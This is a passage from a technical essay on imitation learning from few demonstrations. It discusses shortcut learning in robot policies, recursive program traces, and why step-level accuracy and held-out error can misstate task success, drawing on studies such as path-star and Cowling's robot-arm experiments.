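Even a large set of demonstrations can fit more than one rule, because people often record them in batches, with one task and one camera position at a time. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects robot policies, using Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separately collected sub-datasets. In the selection they analysed, only 165 of 182,158 tasks overlapped between sub-datasets. When they told three policies trained on the collection to put a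 spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke instead, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

To explain this, they consider a dataset with two equal parts. Let $u$ be the instruction, which should determine the action, and $v$ the camera viewpoint, which should not. Within each part, $u$ and $v$ are independent, but the parts have no instructions or viewpoints in common. The viewpoint then reveals which part an example belongs to, which is exactly one bit of information about the instruction. Dividing that bit by the average entropy of $u$ and $v$, a measure of how varied they are, gives a correlation of

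$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two parts, in bits.

If each part has one instruction and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the instruction perfectly. If each part has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and the correlation falls to one third. The viewpoint still identifies the part, but the part no longer determines the instruction.

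Overlap between the parts also helps reduce the correlation between viewpoint and instruction, but the proportions matter too. Suppose one viewpoint and one instruction each make up 90% of the first part and 10% of the second. Every combination then occurs somewhere in the data, but viewpoint and instruction remain correlated. The upper bound on the correlation that Xing and colleagues give therefore does not hold in general, because it falls to zero once both parts contain the same instructions and viewpoints.

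They tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark, with tasks in which an arm moves a bowl onto a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts. In training, each of two sets of starting positions always appeared with its own range of camera angles. The tests swapped the ranges. They made 200 demonstrations for each task by rendering 50 motions from four random viewpoints each.

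When the ranges were narrow or far apart, success on the swapped tests could be zero for all three models, because the camera determined what they did. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together brought success above zero. Adding starting positions helped the two models that take instructions as input. It did not help Diffusion Policy, which takes only images.

More variety can also reduce success on the altered tests. In one experiment, the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint. Success fell to zero for MiniVLA, one of the models that read instructions, because each viewpoint now identified a single task. The team looked for settings at which behaviour changed, so these experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how often it occurs in ordinary data.

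The real-robot experiment is closer to what a user might do. The team recorded 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag there, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. The team fine-tuned π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, on these demonstrations and tested it with the cameras swapped. The robot succeeded in 20% of trials, and it often ignored the instruction and fetched the bag that had been paired with that viewpoint in the demonstrations.

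Adding demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both cameras, raised success to 75% and ended the camera-following. None of the new recordings showed the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. If the third object made up half of each part, the correlation would have fallen from 1 to 0.4.

The extra recordings also added training data, which could account for some of the gain. But the team raised success to 55% without new demonstrations, by generating images of the existing ones from the other camera's position, so breaking the correlation is the more likely explanation.

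Other models might have behaved differently on the same recordings. Gerigk and colleagues ran a similar swap on several policies and found that the policies differed in how they behaved. Variety in the demonstrations helps only if it includes cases on which the competing rules differ. For the subtraction user, twenty easy problems can include every digit from 0 to 9 and still not help, because none of them requires a borrow.

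### Learning a procedure from one to 200 traces

The best evidence that a few demonstrations can be enough comes from Cai, Shin and Song (2017). In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, they trained networks on execution traces, which record every step of an algorithm. At each step, the network calls a named subprogram, performs a basic operation such as writing a digit, or returns.

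Each trace had two versions. In the ordinary version of addition, the program loops over the columns and the network's memory accumulates from column to column. In the recursive version, the program finishes one column, moves left and calls itself. Each call starts with an empty memory, so the network can't learn anything that depends on how many columns it has already done.

The table shows the share of 30 random problems that each network solved. Both versions used the same training problems.

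| Task and training data | Test problems | Ordinary traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces of 2 items | 2 items | 100% | 100% |
| | 3 items | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 20 items | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces of 5 items | 7 items | 100% | 100% |
| | 20 items | 30% | 100% |
| | 70 items | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort, 1 trace of 5 vertices | 5 vertices | 6.7% | 100% |
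| | 70 vertices | 0% | 100% |

(Topological sort puts the points of a network in an order that respects its arrows.)

The ordinary bubble-sort network is nearly a textbook case of edge-case overfitting. Its demonstrations contained only pairs, and it sorted pairs perfectly but almost nothing longer. Making just one of the three necessary calls recursive hardly helped. That version sorted 23% of three-item lists and no eight-item lists.

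Cai and colleagues trained a network to add using just five one-digit sums. When the training traces were recursive, the network could add longer numbers if every column matched one of those sums. For example, it could add 822 + 233 if the five included 8 + 2 and 2 + 3. It failed on such problems when trained on ordinary traces. The result is narrow because the five sums don't cover other pairs of digits.

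They also proved that a recursive addition network is correct for numbers of any length. This was a different network, trained on 200 traces of up to three digits. Because its memory restarts at every call, its behaviour depends on a finite number of local situations. They listed these situations, built 20,181 problems that cover them all, and checked that the network took the right steps on every problem. The proof assumes two numbers of equal length without leading zeros, though they note that both restrictions can be removed. The network had therefore learned the right behaviour in many situations that its 200 traces did not contain.

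Much of this success came from structure the researchers supplied. They provided the subprograms, pointers to the current column, and a row for carried digits, and they wrote the recursion into the traces. A user who records clicks on a screen provides none of this. Recursion also addresses only the gap between short and long problems. If the training sums had never required a carry, recursion would not have taught the network to carry. The check on all local situations would have exposed that omission, though, which is an advantage over testing on a random sample.

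### Preferences written down in advance

Silver and colleagues used a learner called logical program policies, which has explicit preferences. Its rules use "and", "or" and "not" to combine small tests, such as whether the cell to the right of a click is empty. The tests are written in a language of five operations for looking at a cell and its surroundings, and the learner favours short tests.

Their version of the game Nim shows why this works. Two players take turns removing matchsticks from two columns, and the winning tactic is to level the columns. On the grid, this means clicking a matchstick that is next to an empty cell and diagonally above another matchstick. The tactic is simple in a language that describes neighbouring cells, so the learner finds it early. The learner needed fewer than 100 candidate tests, while a search over complete policies might have had to consider more than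 13 billion.

Each click also provides many negative examples, because the learner treats every cell the demonstrator didn't click as one. On a grid of 100 cells, that makes 99 per click. Some of these are wrong, because another click might have been just as good, but they still exclude many rules.

In all six games, five or fewer demonstrations could be enough to learn a policy that generalised perfectly, but results depended on which demonstrations the learner received. Silver and colleagues reported the best of ten training sets as well as the average, because an expert teacher might choose unusually helpful examples. They also found that the features, the preference for fewer tests and the preference for shorter tests each contributed to performance.

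The method keeps 25 candidate policies instead of choosing one, weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit the demonstrations, and takes the action with the most support. This is similar to a version space in which the surviving rules have different weights. If all the simple candidates omit the same step, however, averaging them won't restore it.

A weakness of this approach is that someone has to design the language, and its designers knew what kind of games it was for. TwoLIP, a system from *What to Represent, How to Act* (2026), replaces the hand-made language with tests that a language model proposes after reading the demonstrations. A separate learner then combines these tests into logical rules, again with a preference for simple ones. With at most ten demonstrations, TwoLIP was often competitive with the hand-made language on five of the same games, but did worse on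 one of the harder ones. The same language model, GPT-4.1, did poorly on most of the games when asked to write a whole policy itself. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a current model might do better.

TwoLIP also checks whether its tests are detailed enough. If a demonstrated action and a rejected one give identical results on every test, no rule based on those tests can distinguish them, so the system prompts the language model for more tests. But avoiding such collisions doesn't guarantee generalisation, as the paper acknowledges. With easy subtractions, a learner that can read both digits would never encounter a collision, so it would not be prompted to add a test for whether the top digit is smaller than the bottom one.

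### A small agent trained on 404 demonstrations

*Learning to Act with Task Progress* (Gan, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a setting closer to ordinary agent work. It uses ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with tasks such as heating a cup and putting it on a table. After training on 404 demonstrations from a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, a small pretrained language model, solved 72.4% of 134 unseen tasks. The larger model solved 88.1%.

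Besides its pretraining, the student had a list of the actions allowed at each step and only had to choose one. Such a list can make a large difference. Gan trained another student to reproduce the teacher's reasoning as well as its actions. With the same weights, that student solved 5.0% of the tasks when it wrote its actions freely and 48.3% when it chose from the list.

One version of the main student also learned to label its current stage as finding an object, processing it or delivering it. The training labels came from rules that Gan wrote by hand. With 200 demonstrations, the student with stage labels solved 67.7% of the unseen tasks and the student without them solved 48.0%. With 404 demonstrations, the two students performed equally well. Adding stage labels to the 200 demonstrations gave much of the improvement that came from adding another 204 demonstrations.

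The labels also made success rates vary less between training runs. At 200 demonstrations, Gan trained each version three times on the same data with different random seeds. The standard deviation in success rate was 12.1 percentage points without labels and 2.4 with them. This is what we would expect if the demonstrations fit several policies and the labels ruled some of them out, though some of the difference may reflect how well each run trained.

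The biggest difference was on heating tasks. In 52 pairs of attempts, both versions picked up the right object. The version with labels then heated it in 49 of them, and the version without labels in 28. The version without labels often failed to start the next stage, although its training data included heating tasks.

The unseen tasks all came from the same six families as the training tasks. The 72.4% therefore measures how well the student handles new tasks from those families, and doesn't show how it would handle tasks from other families.

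## How step-level accuracy hides a missing sub-case

An agent can score well on a test that includes a problem type it never learned, if the test counts correct steps. To measure step-level accuracy, evaluators give the agent the correct history before each action, so they need only recordings, not a robot or working software to run the agent in. Task success, the share of whole problems the agent solves on its own, takes more resources to measure.

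The two numbers can differ for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply to the same agent.

### A wrong rule that gets 93% of the digits right

Suppose a user tests the smaller-from-larger rule on 20 new three-digit subtractions. Eighteen need no borrowing, and the rule solves them all. The other two need one borrow, in the units column:

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger |
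|---|---|---|
| 652 − 238 | 414 | 426 |
| 960 − 327 | 633 | 647 |

In each of these, the rule gets the units digit wrong because it subtracts the wrong way round. It gets the tens digit wrong because it never takes away the 1 that the units column borrowed. The hundreds digit is right. The rule therefore gets 18 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 56 of 60 digits right, which is 93%. It solves 18 of the 20 problems and neither of the two that need borrowing. (It can do even better by luck. For 3 − 8 in the units column, both methods write 5.)

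Supplying the correct history makes no difference here, because the rule looks only at the current column. The score is high because the test contains few of the steps that the rule gets wrong. If a share $q$ of the problems belongs to the missing type, and the agent gets $k$ of the $n$ steps wrong in each of those and everything else right, its step-level accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{qk}{n}.$$

In the example, $q = 0.1$, $k = 2$ and $n = 3$. The failure lowers step-level accuracy even less in longer tasks. In tasks of 30 steps, about the length of the *Work2Skill* recordings, an agent that makes one wrong decision in a tenth of its tasks has a step-level accuracy of 99.7%, even if it fails every task of that type.

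The score also depends on how common the missing type is in the test. On uniformly random three-digit subtractions with a non-negative answer, the rule solves only the 33.6% that need no borrowing, or 136,125 of 405,450. (The first number is 55 × 55 × 45, because 55 pairs of digits need no borrowing in the units column, 55 in the tens, and 45 in the hundreds, where neither digit can be 0.)

Over the same 405,450 problems, counting any leading zeros, the rule gets 60% of the units digits right, 36% of the tens and 56% of the hundreds. Its step-level accuracy on the full task is therefore 51%, compared with 93% on the user's test. Scoring each problem type separately would show that the rule fails completely at borrowing in both.

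### Why small error rates multiply

Task success can also be low when no particular type is missing. If every step has one right action and the agent can't undo a mistake, it solves a problem only by getting every step right. The probability of that is

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{earlier steps right}).$$

If every factor equals $p$, the product is $p^n$. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right then solves 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of 20-step problems. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) discusses the same argument for language models. With an error rate of 1% per token, a model has a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake.

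The first formula is exact under those conditions. The shortcut $p^n$ also makes the large assumption that every step of every problem is equally hard. An agent with 95% average step accuracy on 20-step problems makes one mistake per problem on average, but it could solve anywhere from none to 95% of the problems. It solves none if it makes exactly one mistake in each, and 95% if all its mistakes fall in 5% of them.

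A phone agent can get more steps right than another and still complete fewer tasks. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scored several agents on the same set of difficult instructions. Qwen-VL-MAX got 46.9% of steps and 29.8% of tasks right, while OS-Atlas-Pro-7B got 61.4% of steps but only 14.3% of tasks right. If each agent had been equally accurate on every step, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B would have completed more tasks, so the errors of Qwen-VL-MAX were presumably more concentrated in a few tasks. Scoring only the type of action, such as a click or a scroll, would have been even more misleading, because OS-Atlas-Pro-7B chose the right type 95.9% of the time.

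The assumption of equal difficulty also hides a missing sub-case. Suppose two agents both get 99.7% of steps right on 30-step tasks. One slips at random, about once in 300 steps, and solves 0.9967³⁰ ≈ 90% of tasks. The other fails only at a step it never learned, which comes up once in a tenth of tasks, so it also solves 90%. The agents have the same step-level accuracy and overall task success, but if the user ran a failed task again, the first would probably succeed, while the second would fail in the same way every time.

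### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

So far, a mistake has simply ended the attempt. Often the agent continues, in a situation that the demonstrator never got into, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic bound on this effect in 2010. Let $\varepsilon$ be the agent's average error rate in the situations the demonstrator visits, and $T$ the number of steps. The expected number of wrong steps in a rollout is then at most

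$$T^2 \varepsilon.$$

The chance that the agent makes a first mistake somewhere in a task is at most $T\varepsilon$, and that mistake can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. For the agent with one slip in 300 steps and tasks of 30 steps, the bound is 3 wrong steps per task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, and an agent that can recover from mistakes can stay close to 0.1.

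A natural way to recognise compounding error is to see whether failures increase with length. This is a useful hint but can easily mislead, because a longer problem also has more chances to contain the missing case. The smaller-from-larger rule never slips, and its success still falls steeply as the numbers get longer:

| Digits in each number | Random problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 34% |
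| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 10% |

Each extra digit multiplies the success rate by about 0.55, the share of digit pairs that need no borrowing. Someone who saw only this table could reasonably conclude that the agent gets each column right 55% of the time and that its errors compound across columns.

To tell compounding errors from a missing sub-case, the user has to vary problem length while keeping the problem type fixed. Failures that increase with length within a type suggest compounding, while failures confined to one type at every length suggest a missing sub-case. On subtractions without borrowing, the smaller-from-larger rule is always correct, while an agent that makes slips gets worse as the problems get longer. On two-digit subtractions that need a borrow, the rule fails every time, even though such short problems leave little room for errors to accumulate.

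The distinction affects what the user should do next. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that an agent whose errors merely accumulate may have learned a good plan and failed to carry it out. A program that checks its work and backtracks might then correct those errors. Checking can reveal that an agent doesn't know how to borrow, but backtracking only gives it another chance to apply the same wrong rule.

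### When the correct history gives away the answer

Behaviour cloning, like a step-level test, supplies the correct history before each action. For language models, this is called *teacher forcing*, because the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output. In some tasks, the correct history makes almost every step trivial, so the agent can score well without learning the one decision that matters.

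Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the *path-star task* to show this. In each graph, several arms extend from a start node, and each arm is a chain of nodes. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must write the path from the start to the goal, one node at a time.

The model's only real decision is which arm to enter. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, because only one connection leads into each node. Once the model is on an arm, it can just look up the last node in the list and copy the node that comes after it.

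During training, the model is given the correct path so far, so this lookup predicts every node after the start except the first, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs each. The test graphs were new but had the same shape. The last column below is calculated from the task's design, assuming a random first choice and a perfect lookup afterwards, which is close to what the models did.

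| Arms | Nodes to write after the start | Whole paths right, three models | Random choice of arm | Implied step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48.5–49.8% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 19 | 48.7–49.2% | 50% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 19.1–20.2% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 4 | 8.1–10.3% | 10% | 77.5% |

All the models did about as well as guessing. Making the path longer raises the step-level score because it adds trivial steps, but it doesn't change the chance of solving the problem. With two arms of 39 nodes, the same calculation gives a step-level score of 98.7%.

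Further tests support this explanation. When given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first node, the small transformer finished the path almost perfectly, even on arms about 40 nodes long. This rules out compounding error as the main cause, since the failure happens at the first decision.

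The models could also learn a solution under other conditions. When they had to write the path backwards from the goal, so that every step was a lookup, they got at least 96% of paths right on all the graphs in the table. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the correct history with uninformative placeholders, which removed the lookup. The pretrained GPT-2 then solved four of six graph shapes almost perfectly and the other two not at all. The smaller models mostly failed because they could not fit the training data without the lookup.

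GPT-2 did no better when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it to predict only the first node, which suggests that the easy steps don't simply distract the model from the hard one. The researchers conclude that the first node is hard to learn in isolation, and that the later nodes would have helped the model discover the backward search if it hadn't already learned to predict them by lookup.

In the path-star failure, the model fails at one kind of step, choosing an arm, rather than on one type of problem, so this is not quite edge-case overfitting. The model picks an arm at random and therefore gets a random share of the problems right. The failure also doesn't come from a shortage of demonstrations, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it could persist with unlimited data. But someone training an agent on a few demonstrations can run into the same effect. If an office task has one real decision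 and 29 routine clicks, step-level accuracy mostly measures the clicks.

Ordinary arithmetic may contain a milder version. Suppose an agent writes the answer to 523 − 187 from left to right. Subtracting 1 from 5 gives 4, but the correct first digit is 3. An agent that is shown the 3 can infer that the tens column needs a borrow without working it out from the lower digits. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when it wasn't shown the correct earlier digits, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse order. They take this as a hint that some such cheat occurs in addition, but could not identify it exactly.

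### Replies to the path-star result

Bachmann and Nagarajan presented the task as evidence against next-token training in general, but later work has weakened that conclusion considerably. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, first reproduced the failure, with none of 11 training runs succeeding at any size from two to five arms. When he instead listed each arm's connections together and in order, and put the question before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded at every size.

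This version of the task is much easier because the right first node is always a fixed distance before the goal in the list, so a model can find it by counting. A more informative change kept the connections shuffled and added training examples that repeated the same graph with a different goal. These pairs show the model that the answer depends on the goal. With them, the larger version of a model that can relate every part of its input to every other part succeeded in at least 91% of runs at each size. Ordinary language models, which can use only earlier text, still failed.

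*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) also solved the task with that kind of model. It kept standard next-token prediction but hid or replaced some of the correct earlier nodes during training. A model that has to predict the second node on an arm without seeing the first must trace several connections instead of looking up one, which gives it practice at part of the backward search. The model failed without such a change, even on graphs with only nine nodes. The change made the task learnable, although the model struggled as the arms became longer or more numerous.

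Frydenlund concludes that the training included too much help of the wrong kind, and that the cheat is only part of the problem. He also shows that preventing the cheat isn't strictly necessary. These results are good evidence that next-token training can teach this sort of decision if the examples and history are arranged well. The step-level score is still misleading, because in the runs that fail, the model gets every node right except the one that required a decision.

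### Credit for only one valid action

A recording contains one action per situation, but several may be equally good. For example, a user can save a file from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut. A test that compares the agent's action with the recorded one marks the unrecorded method as wrong.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to use phones and websites, gives a small constructed example of how far step-level accuracy can mislead. The agent faces a single situation with three possible actions. Two are valid, but the demonstrator used only one of them, and the third makes the task fail. The table shows how often two policies choose each action.

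| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated action | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Other valid action | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Invalid action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Matching score | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True success | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The matching score counts only the first row, while true success is the sum of the first two rows. From Policy 1 to Policy 2, the score doubles but the success rate falls by almost half, so anyone choosing by score would pick the worse policy. These numbers are invented and cover a single step, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Across the team's saved checkpoints, matching scores and task success had a correlation of 0.76.

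The same effect can hide a missing sub-case. Suppose that, during training, an agent picks up the demonstrator's habit of using the menu instead of the shortcut, but also loses the ability to handle a rare type of task. The menu habit raises accuracy on many steps without changing the results. Losing the rare task type lowers accuracy on only a few steps, even though every task of that type now fails. Overall step-level accuracy can easily go up. Three-digit subtraction avoids this problem because each column has only one correct digit.

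Errors in the recordings also distort step-level accuracy. Yang and colleagues found wrong action types or screen positions in roughly 20% of AndroidControl, a commonly used set of phone recordings. A perfect agent would lose credit on those steps, while an agent that copied the errors might gain it.

They also derive a guarantee that connects the matching score with task success. Let $M$ be the average probability the agent gives to the demonstrated action, and $\eta$ the average probability it gives to other valid actions, both measured on the recorded situations. For tasks of up to $H$ steps,

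$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta).$$

The term in brackets is the average chance of an invalid action. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, between how often the agent meets a situation and how often that situation appears in the recordings. If the agent meets exactly the recorded mix of situations at every step, $C = 1$.

In the three-action example, $H$ and $C$ are both 1, and the formula gives the exact success rates. Its guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With 20 steps, $C = 1$ and a 5% chance of an invalid action, it guarantees only a success rate of at least zero.

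The condition on $C$ matters most for a missing sub-case, because the guarantee holds only if every situation the agent reaches also occurs in the recordings. If no recorded subtraction needs a borrow, a column like 3 − 7 violates that condition, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle it correctly. If borrowing is present but much rarer in the recordings than in use, $C$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The user also can't calculate $\eta$ from the recordings, because they don't show which other actions would have been valid.

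### Tracing failures to the first wrong step

An older study shows what a user can learn by reading failed attempts instead of averaging over steps. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 200 demonstrations of long division to find remainders, such as the remainder of 1862 divided by 16. In earlier work, a transformer trained on two million questions and answers solved fewer than 40% of such problems.

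A script generated demonstrations that followed the steps a person might take on squared paper. The steps were writing digits in particular squares, looking back at others, and adding notes such as which of two digits was larger. In the test, the model produced all these steps itself. A second program corrected the model only when it misreported what it had written in a square, by supplying the digit actually there.

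The model solved 81.8% of 500 new problems. It solved 60.2% when the demonstrations left out the notes, and 1.0% when they contained only the written digits, the version closest to a plain recording of keystrokes.

Recchia then read the 91 failed attempts and found the first error in each.

| First error | Problems |
|---|---|
| Copying the finished answer into the required form | 44 |
| Copying a number from one part of the page to another | 13 |
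| Copying out the problem at the start | 12 |
| Comparing two numbers | 12 |
| Subtracting | 6 |
| Other, such as not bringing down a digit | 4 |

In 44 of the 91 failures, the model did the whole calculation correctly and then miscopied the result, often by a single digit. Other copying errors bring the total to 69, so most of the failures don't seem to come from a wrong rule for division.

The failures were also concentrated at the final step. The model reached that step without an error in 453 of the 500 problems, then failed there in 44 of them, or 9.7%. All the earlier steps together caused only 47 failures. In a solution of 200 actions, getting the last one wrong in 9.7% of problems would lower step-level accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

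A user who knew this could add demonstrations of the final copying step, or let a program read the answer from the page. Checking which remainders the model miscopied would still be useful. If the errors were mostly in long remainders, the model might have learned to copy only short ones, which would be a missing sub-case within a single step.

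## Held-out error compared with success on the task

The examples so far show that an agent can do well on individual steps and still fail whole tasks, but not how often this happens. Robotics researchers have measured this by comparing a policy's error on held-out demonstrations, which it did not see in training, with its success when it controls the robot. A robot's action is a set of joint positions, so the error is the distance between the predicted positions and the demonstrator's, and the *held-out error* is the average of this distance over the held-out demonstrations.

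### Four kinds of policy on one robot arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball placed among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations on a low-cost arm, kept 25 for testing, and trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest, usually several times with different random seeds.

Of the four policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had been pretrained on large robot datasets. Each policy predicts a series of future positions and carries out part of it before using new camera images. That part is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. The held-out error covers the same steps.

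The comparison uses 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts, which Cowling first described in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026). Each rollout started from one of ten fixed arrangements of the balls and lasted at most 30 seconds.

More demonstrations lowered the held-out error and raised success for every kind of policy. For example, ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. The two measures therefore correlate, but this could be only because both depend on the amount of data. To check, Cowling simulated what the correlation would be if success depended only on the number of demonstrations. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means lower error always goes with higher success and 0 means no relation. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on "trimmed" recordings, without the idle frames at the start.

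| Policy | Error and success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with equal numbers of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The first two columns of correlations are nearly the same, so held-out error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. None of the values in the last column differs reliably from zero, partly because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points. If two policies trained on the same data are about equally good, the difference between their scores is mostly chance, and no measure could predict it.

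Held-out error was misleading for comparing different kinds of policy. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success rate across the five rows was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

The +0.90 correlation is limited evidence for two reasons. With only five policies to rank, chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 4% of the time. The comparison is also unfair to ACT, because errors grow as policies predict further ahead, and ACT's error covers the longest period. But SmolVLA and π0.5 predict over the same 50 steps, and at 200 demonstrations their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

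### The arm that never starts

Most of that gap comes from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest position, the most common failure in the study. This happened in 96% of rollouts with the untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% with SmolVLA and 9% with the trimmed Diffusion Policy, but never with ACT or π0.5.

No held-out demonstration can contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The untrimmed recordings begin with a short idle period, but the correct prediction there is to hold still, so a policy that always holds still at rest is right on almost all of those frames. In a test on recordings, the demonstrator soon moves the arm, and the policy can predict the rest of the task well. On the robot, the arm stays at rest when the policy holds still, so the policy keeps holding still until time runs out.

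Cowling compares the failure to the *inertia problem* in driving, where a car stopped at a red light never starts moving again. The moment of starting also adds little to the average error, because it occurs only once in a demonstration of about 535 frames, or 18 seconds.

A policy that never starts fails on every problem, so this isn't edge-case overfitting as defined earlier. But held-out error misses both this failure and edge-case overfitting because the test recordings don't include the situation in which the policy goes wrong.

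The best evidence for the cause comes from Cowling's removal of idle frames from the training recordings. In four matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy's success rate went from 5% (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49% (34 of 70), while its held-out error got slightly worse. The two errors aren't strictly comparable because the trimmed test recordings contain different frames, but nothing in them indicated a tenfold improvement in success rate.

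π0.5 and ACT also trained on idle frames and always started, so idle frames don't fully explain why other policies got stuck. Diffusion Policy's short horizon may contribute. Its 24 steps last 0.8 seconds, so a whole predicted sequence can fall within the idle period, while ACT's 100 steps cover more than three seconds. However, horizon length doesn't explain why SmolVLA got stuck and π0.5 didn't, since their horizons are equal.

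The robot tests also took place in dimmer light than the recordings. In a separate test with brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. Held-out recordings made in the original lighting can't reveal this sensitivity to lighting either.

### Success after the arm has started

Held-out error seems to predict success much better when rollouts in which the arm never started are excluded. For SmolVLA, held-out error had a correlation of −0.81 with success among the rollouts that started, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the rollouts it started and π0.5 in 73%, which is consistent with their nearly equal held-out errors.

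The number of demonstrations could again account for much of the −0.81 correlation, because the correlation covers all five data sizes and held-out error followed the number of demonstrations almost perfectly. It still shows that the weak overall relation comes largely from one kind of failure and not from noise throughout the task.

Whether a policy starts also explains most of the differences between SmolVLA policies trained on the same data. Four policies were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, and their held-out errors differed by about 1%. In ten rollouts each, they started 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. A user who trained only one of them could have judged SmolVLA very good or very bad, and held-out error would not have helped predict which.

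Cowling's averages cover one task on one arm in one laboratory, and a different task might not allow the arm to get stuck at all. Success also varied between ball positions, which the averages don't show. The two positions with the lowest success, 22% and 25%, were the two farthest from any green ball in the set of 12 demonstrations, while the position with the highest, 45%, was close to a green ball in that set. We would expect this if policies do better near the cases they have seen, but ten positions are too few to establish that they do.

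### Why a diffusion policy's loss can rise while its actions improve

So far, "error" has meant the distance between predicted and demonstrated positions. Engineers more often watch the *validation loss*, which is the training objective computed on held-out data. The two are nearly the same for ACT, but they can move in opposite directions for a diffusion policy.

A diffusion policy learns by repairing damaged actions. During training, a program takes a demonstrated action sequence $a$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$, and asks the network to work out the noise. In simplified notation, the loss is the average of

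$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a + \sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ s) \rVert^2$$

over many noise samples and strengths, where $s$ is the situation and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in stages until a clean sequence remains.

Cowling scored 700 checkpoints saved during 70 training runs. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, which uses a similar method, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. But the error in their actions stayed about level with few demonstrations and fell with many, by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy trained on 200. ACT's loss hardly changed.

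Cowling's explanation is that a network trained for a long time on a few demonstrations memorises their actions and pulls every noisy input towards one of them. If the correct action on a held-out frame is $a$ and the network pulls towards the nearest memorised action, $a'$, its estimate of the noise is off by $|a - a'|/\sigma$. A difference of 0.05 then adds 0.25 to the squared loss when $\sigma = 0.1$, but only 0.0025 when $\sigma = 1$. So a memorised action that is close enough to work on the robot can still cause a large loss at low noise levels. Earlier in training, the network pulls less strongly towards memorised actions and avoids this penalty, although the actions it finally produces are worse.

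This account fits the results, including the flat loss for ACT, which doesn't train by removing noise. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at a tenth of its planned length, when its action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

### Choosing a checkpoint

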